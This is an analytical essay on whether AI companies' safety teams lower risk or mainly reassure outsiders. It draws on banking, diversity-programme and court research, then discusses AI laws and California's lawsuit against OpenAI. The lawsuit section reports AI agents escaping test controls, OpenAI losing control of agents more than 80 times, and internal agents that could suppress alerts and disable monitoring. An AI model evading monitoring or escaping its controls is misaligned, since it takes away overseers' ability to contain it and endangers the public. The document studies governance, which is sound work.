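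Licensing helps explain how, because traders may relax as soon as they hear about the appointment, whether or not the officer can stop them. In the earlier example, relaxed traders let through half of the reckless trades, and an officer who stopped half of those left 25%. An officer with enough authority to stop 80% of them would leave 10%, half the original figure, even though the traders relaxed just as much.

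Power helps only if the officer uses it to reduce risk. An officer who wants to use the full permitted limit could do more damage with a higher rank. The studies also measured different outcomes, and a bank can hold many derivatives without taking much risk if it uses them as insurance.

Investors may not reward strong risk management until something goes wrong. Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with stronger risk management had better share returns during the financial crisis but not in ordinary years. In an ordinary year, a chief executive judged on that year's share price therefore had little reason to give the risk officer more power.

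### What licensing would look like in an AI company

If the banking evidence applies to AI companies, a company that appoints a head of safety without real authority should take at least as much risk as before. Appointing one who can stop a release and report directly to the board should reduce risk. OpenAI's safety chief reports through a vice president who also runs research, which is closer to the arrangement at the six banks that did badly, but six banks are a weak basis for a forecast.

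Licensing would probably appear first in small decisions. Because the safety team reviews tests, an engineer might stop confirming that a test environment is cut off from the internet. A product team might run fewer checks of its own before handing over a model, and a manager might give an AI agent access to more internal systems because somebody monitors it. The colleagues doing the reviewing and monitoring might, in turn, be relying on these people to take their usual precautions.

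A head of safety who followed the risk officers' agenda might treat the company's risk thresholds as amounts of risk it was free to take, and approve weaker safeguards whenever a model tested comfortably below one. The company's records would then show models and safeguards moving closer to the limits after the appointment without breaking any rule.

A company could test for licensing without waiting for an accident. It could assign safety reviewers to a random half of its engineering groups and give the other half reviewers six months later. During those six months, it would plant harmless faults in both halves, such as a supposedly isolated test environment with a connection to a dummy server. If engineers with reviewers caught 50 of 100 faults and those without caught 80, having reviewers would have made engineers less careful. The company would also have to count the faults that remained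 after review, because if there were fewer than 20, the reviewers would still have made it safer.

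## Whether a safety team reassures outsiders more than it should

Critics who accuse AI companies of safetywashing usually mean that the companies want to look more careful than they are. Outsiders can rarely establish what a company wants, but they can test whether knowing about its safety team makes people trust it more than its conduct warrants, as it should if the team serves as reputational cover. A researcher could show two groups the same conduct, tell only one group about the team, and compare how much each group trusts the company. Psychologists have run this experiment with diversity programmes.

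### The same conduct, with and without a diversity programme

Kaiser, Major and colleagues (2013), in *Presumed Fair*, ran six experiments on White Americans. In one, 39 male students reviewed the pay of a man and a woman from each of a company's ten departments. The men and women were equally qualified on average, but the women earned 81% as much. Some students had read that the company valued diversity and offered diversity training, while the rest had read a general mission statement. On a scale from 1 to 10, those who had read about the diversity programme rated the likelihood of sex discrimination at 6.85, while the others rated it at 8.53. Both groups remembered the pay gap equally well, so the programme changed how the students interpreted it.

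In another experiment, participants read a real newspaper article about women suing the drug company Novartis. For half of them, the article included one sentence saying that a magazine for working mothers had named Novartis among the country's 100 best companies. Those readers found the women's case less convincing.

The table lists all six experiments, and in each one the sign of commitment to diversity worked in the company's favour. The effect size, d, is the difference between the two groups' average answers divided by the typical spread of answers within a group. Researchers conventionally call 0.2 small and 0.8 large.

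| Participants | Sign of commitment to diversity | What they judged | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 245 White adults | Diversity statement | How fairly a company treated minorities | 0.21 |
| 150 White adults | Diversity statement | Whether a Black employee's claim was valid | 0.39 |
| 66 White men | Training on women's success | Whether they would side with women suing over hiring | 0.49 |
| 61 White men | Magazine award | Whether the case against Novartis was valid | 0.75 |
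| 53 White adults who had managed staff | Their own employer's diversity efforts | Whether a Black employee's claim was valid | 0.79 |
| 39 White male students | Diversity statement and training | Whether a company discriminated against women | 0.92 |

The smaller the sample, the larger the effect in the table. Small samples produce bigger swings by chance, and journals are more likely to publish results that support a hypothesis, so the true effects may be closer to the smaller ones at the top of the table. The experiments also used different methods, which could explain part of the pattern.

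Some of the participants' trust was also reasonable. In the experiment with 150 people, the only information participants had about how the company treated minorities was one employee's lawsuit. Dobbin and Kalev found that some diversity programmes work, so hearing about one is a reason to doubt a complaint slightly more. Trust is harder to defend among the students who saw the salaries, or among the 66 men, who saw a company shortlist seven men and three women from 20 men and 20 women with identical credentials.

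The largest experiment also shows that giving people figures on a company's conduct can reduce the effect. Some participants learned that the company had promoted 28% of its White employees and 10% of its minority employees, while others learned that it had promoted 25% of each. Those who saw the equal record rated the company's fairness 1.37 points higher on a seven-point scale, more than four times the 0.30 points that the diversity statement added. Among those who saw the unequal record, the statement's effect could easily have been due to chance.

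Participants who read a diversity statement also liked the complaining employee less. If the same happens with AI, outsiders would be slower to believe a researcher's accusation against a company known for its safety work than one against a company without that reputation.

All the participants were White, and three of the six samples contained only men. *It's fair for us* (Brady, Kaiser and colleagues) later found a similar effect among women, who thought a company treated women more fairly if it offered diversity training, even when its hiring had disadvantaged women. *Insidious procedures* (Kirby, Kaiser and Major, 2015) compared a diversity award with an award for something else, which helps to separate the effect of the diversity work from that of winning an award. It concluded that diversity awards make unfair practices look legitimate.

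### Judges who accepted the policy as proof

Volunteers paid 25 cents to fill in an online questionnaire may not think very hard about it, but federal judges have lawyers on both sides telling them what to examine. In *When organizations rule*, Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011) studied a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions in employment discrimination cases from 1965 to 1999. They looked for "deference", where a judge treated an employer's policy, office or procedure as evidence that the employer had not discriminated, without properly examining whether it worked.

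In one case, a woman said her supervisor had harassed her. Her employer's complaints procedure required her to report harassment to her supervisor first and did not protect her from retaliation. The judge acknowledged these defects but still ruled for the employer, writing that "any reasonable policy will do".

Deference became more common as such policies spread. Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015), in *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, used the same opinions and found deference in 20% to 30% of trial court opinions in the 1970s and 1980s and in more than 35% by 1999. In the appeal courts, the share rose from zero before 1980 to almost 30% by the mid-1990s.

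Krieger and colleagues also estimated how deference related to the outcome. For each policy or office that a judge deferred to, the employee's odds of winning at least a partial victory were about a third as high (e^−1.10, or 0.33). Employees won at least a partial victory in 43% of the cases (odds of 0.75), and one instance of deference would lower that chance to 20% (odds of 0.25). If the judge instead examined a policy and found it adequate, the chance would fall to about 19%. Deference to an unexamined policy therefore helped an employer almost as much as a finding that the policy was adequate.

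A judge who had already decided for the employer might have cited its policies to justify the ruling. Krieger and colleagues could not rule this out, but they give reasons to doubt that it explains everything. The pattern held when they compared opinions by the same judge, and it was strongest among liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favour employees. They also could not tell which employers had discriminated, and some of the judges who deferred probably reached the right result.

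### Trust in AI safety teams

The judges deferred most when the employee had little clout and when the case depended on something they could not observe directly, such as the employer's intentions. Both conditions apply to AI safety, because legislators and customers can't see how likely a model is to cause a disaster, and the people it might harm are mostly strangers with no organisation to represent them.

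To run the test on AI companies, researchers could show participants the same record of security incidents at a fictional laboratory. One group would also read that the laboratory has a safety team that can only advise, another that it has a team that can block releases, and a third that it has no team. Each group would then estimate how many incidents the laboratory would have the next year. If laboratories with teams really had 10% fewer incidents than those without, but participants expected 50% fewer, the teams would be reassuring people too much, even if everyone on them was sincere. If participants also expected an advisory team to reduce incidents as much as one that could block releases, companies would have little reputational reason to give their teams more power.

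Safety teams can also make the public more worried. OpenAI's evaluators provided the evidence for rating Astra a Critical cybersecurity risk, and researchers who resign or lose their jobs make headlines that a company without safety staff would avoid. Kaiser and colleagues suggest that people may become more vigilant if they assume a company adopted its diversity programme in response to a lawsuit. People who followed the Hugging Face attack could likewise see OpenAI's new controls as a response to it and become more vigilant.

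### Laws built on companies' own rules

Trusting a safety team too much does more damage when the law relies mainly on a company's internal rules. SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and to report serious safety incidents to the state. It also bars them from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The attorney general can seek penalties for violations. But each developer sets its own standards and doesn't need state approval for them. A company must describe how it uses outside assessors, but doesn't have to hire any.

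The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also starts from a framework that the company writes. Companies sign the code voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, but those with the most capable models must then send their framework to the EU's AI Office and normally have independent evaluators test the model. There are exceptions, such as when a company cannot find a qualified evaluator. The European Commission can demand documents and fine companies that break the Act, so somebody outside the company can question whether its standards are good enough.

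Illinois adds outside audits. If the auditors only compare a company's conduct with its own framework, they will catch broken promises but miss promises that were too weak. Such audits made no clear difference to pollution or accidents in the chemical industry.

The White House accord of September 2026 includes an outside auditor, internal controls and a board committee, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. It carries the greatest risk of false reassurance of the four, because its signatories gained a public ceremony with the president without making a binding commitment. It has had some effect, since OpenAI linked its agreements with embedded assessors to the accord.

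A legislature could avoid repeating the judges' mistake in any of these laws, but it would have to require companies to report both their procedures and their results, such as how many dangerous faults testers found and how many of those the company fixed before release. SB 53's incident reports are a start because they give the state evidence of conduct that doesn't depend on how convincing the framework looks.

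### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

An AI company's statements about safety may be used against it in court, whereas employers used their diversity policies as a defence. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. He alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict controls and constant oversight, while ignoring or missing signs that its agents had escaped (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

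IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes the two claims in the lawsuit. One is that OpenAI, partly by making misleading statements about safety, violated the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other is that its testing created a public nuisance, meaning a harm to a whole community or a considerable number of people. California Attorney General Rob Bonta says OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though these are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

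An OpenAI spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab". He said OpenAI had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand the problem and had published detailed technical and independent reports, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Other laboratories, including Anthropic, have had similar accidents, but that would be a weak defence if OpenAI had told the public something false about its own testing.

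Bonta also uses OpenAI's own safety findings. Associated Press reports that he cites the company's October disclosure that some of its internal agents could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and a later research report that found models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. In the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), his office calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had chosen to test models in a flawed environment when it knew they were dangerous. OpenAI knew this largely because its staff had evaluated them.

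A safety team can therefore expose its company to legal risk by creating a record of what executives knew. This gives executives a reason to act on warnings, but also to discourage staff from writing them down. A court could make the second response less tempting by giving smaller penalties to companies that disclose promptly. Precise promises carry a similar risk. A judge can check whether a company provided the "constant oversight" it promised, but a promise to "sufficiently minimize" risk is so vague that it would be hard to prove false.

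Bonta has asked for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, which would cost OpenAI little. If a court counted the 80 incidents as 80 violations, each defendant would owe $200,000, though the court could count violations differently. He has also asked the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, which could matter much more.

Bonta had relied partly on OpenAI's internal governance. When he cleared the company's restructuring in 2025, he signed a binding agreement that required, among other things, an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to a Politico report summarised in Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). The committee did not prevent the attack, but Bonta did not treat its existence as proof that OpenAI was safe. After the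 attack, he opened an investigation and demanded documents.

The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) quotes Bonta's complaint, via the news site CyberScoop, as saying that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with only public information, "self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages. Pusateri said the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to. If a state attorney general has trouble getting the records, ordinary customers have little chance of judging a safety team for themselves.

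California also has a financial interest in the industry. The Los Angeles Times cites a report that the state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and says this money helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. Bonta sued anyway, but an outside enforcer with this much money at stake may not always sue.

### The argument about working inside a laboratory

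Some people who fear advanced AI refuse to work for the companies building it, even on safety. They argue that a safety team makes it easier for a laboratory to hire talented people who would otherwise have moral doubts. It also reassures investors, who worry about lawsuits and scandals, and it lets lobbyists tell legislators that the company already has the problem under control. If the laboratory grows faster as a result, the safety researcher may help create more danger than she removes.

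Parts of this argument have reasonable support. Wiblin and Amodei both say a reputation for safety helps with recruiting, and Meyer and Rowan thought prestigious departments made it easier to raise money. It is less clear how much any company's growth depends on its safety team. OpenAI and Anthropic attract investors mainly because they sell some of the best models, and OpenAI kept raising money after it dissolved Superalignment.

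People who choose to work inside AI companies reply that outsiders cannot get the same knowledge. An employee can see models before release and learn which safeguards fail in practice, and she may later take that experience to a regulator or a nonprofit. Insiders can also change what the industry considers normal, as when other companies adopted model cards from Google and safety frameworks from Anthropic. Insiders who write a company's promises also give outsiders something to enforce. SB 53 makes a company answerable for failing to follow its own framework, so a clear rule that an employee fought for in 2025 could still constrain executives after she has left.

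Deciding whether to join a safety team is different from deciding whether the team should exist, but both sides tend to treat the two as the same. If a laboratory already has 50 safety researchers, an unknown fifty-first adds almost nothing to its reputation but may do useful work. A famous critic of AI who joins the same team gives the company much more cover. Her fame also gives her bargaining power, which she could use before signing to ask for a written right to publish or to talk to outside evaluators. In either case the company might hire somebody else if the candidate refused, so the decision depends on how much better the candidate would do the job than that person.

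What a safety researcher learns inside an AI company helps the public only if confidentiality agreements let her share it, and a norm spreads only if other companies can see it. The three dismissals at OpenAI in October 2026, whatever the reasons for them, weaken the case for working inside because they make employees less sure about what they may tell outsiders. The best argument for working inside is that some of the work can last without the company's goodwill, such as a published test that other laboratories can run or a threshold that a court can read.

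### When reassurance could outweigh the benefit

The reassurance a safety team provides can cancel out its benefit if it leads the company to release more. Suppose, for illustration, that a team cuts the risk of each release by a fraction d, but the trust it creates lets the company increase its number of releases by a fraction g. Total risk is the number of releases multiplied by the risk of each, so the team multiplies total risk by (1 − d)(1 + g). Total risk falls only if that product is below 1, so g must be less than d / (1 − d).

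If d is 20%, the break-even value of g is 0.2 / 0.8, or 25%. Without a safety team, a company that makes ten releases a year, each with a 0.1% chance of causing a serious accident, should expect 0.01 accidents a year. With the team, the chance per release falls to 0.08%, so the company should expect slightly fewer accidents (0.0096) if it makes 12 releases a year and slightly more (0.0104) if it makes 13.

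A weak team can raise total risk with much less reassurance. If d is only 5%, the break-even g is about 5.3%, or roughly one extra release for every 19. This matters because outsiders may give weak and strong teams similar credit, as judges did with policies they had not examined. Suppose either kind of team led to 10% more releases. A team that cut the risk of each release by 20% would lower total risk by 12% (0.8 × 1.1 = 0.88), while a team that cut it by 5% would raise total risk by 4.5% (0.95 × 1.1 = 1.045).

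Nobody has measured d or g at an AI company. To estimate g, researchers would need to know how many models the company would have released if investors, customers and legislators had never heard of its safety team. Comparing the number of releases before and after the company created the team would not work, because companies also release more models when they have more chips or stronger competitors. A team with real power might also delay or cancel launches, which would make g negative.

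The calculation treats all releases as equally dangerous. Total risk would rise less than the formula predicts if reassurance mostly led to extra releases of minor updates, and more if it led to the release of models that a worried public would have stopped. The formula also leaves out accidents before release, including the Hugging Face attack, and it assumes that d already accounts for colleagues who become less careful because a safety team exists, as may have happened in banks.

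OpenAI would probably object to counting every extra release as added risk. In a post quoted by the Los Angeles Times, Altman and the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued that giving many people access to AI helps society learn to withstand its dangers. If they are right, some extra releases could lower the risk of later ones. But the calculation covers only one company. If its safety team helped persuade legislators that the whole industry could regulate itself, the extra releases would include those of competitors with no safety team.
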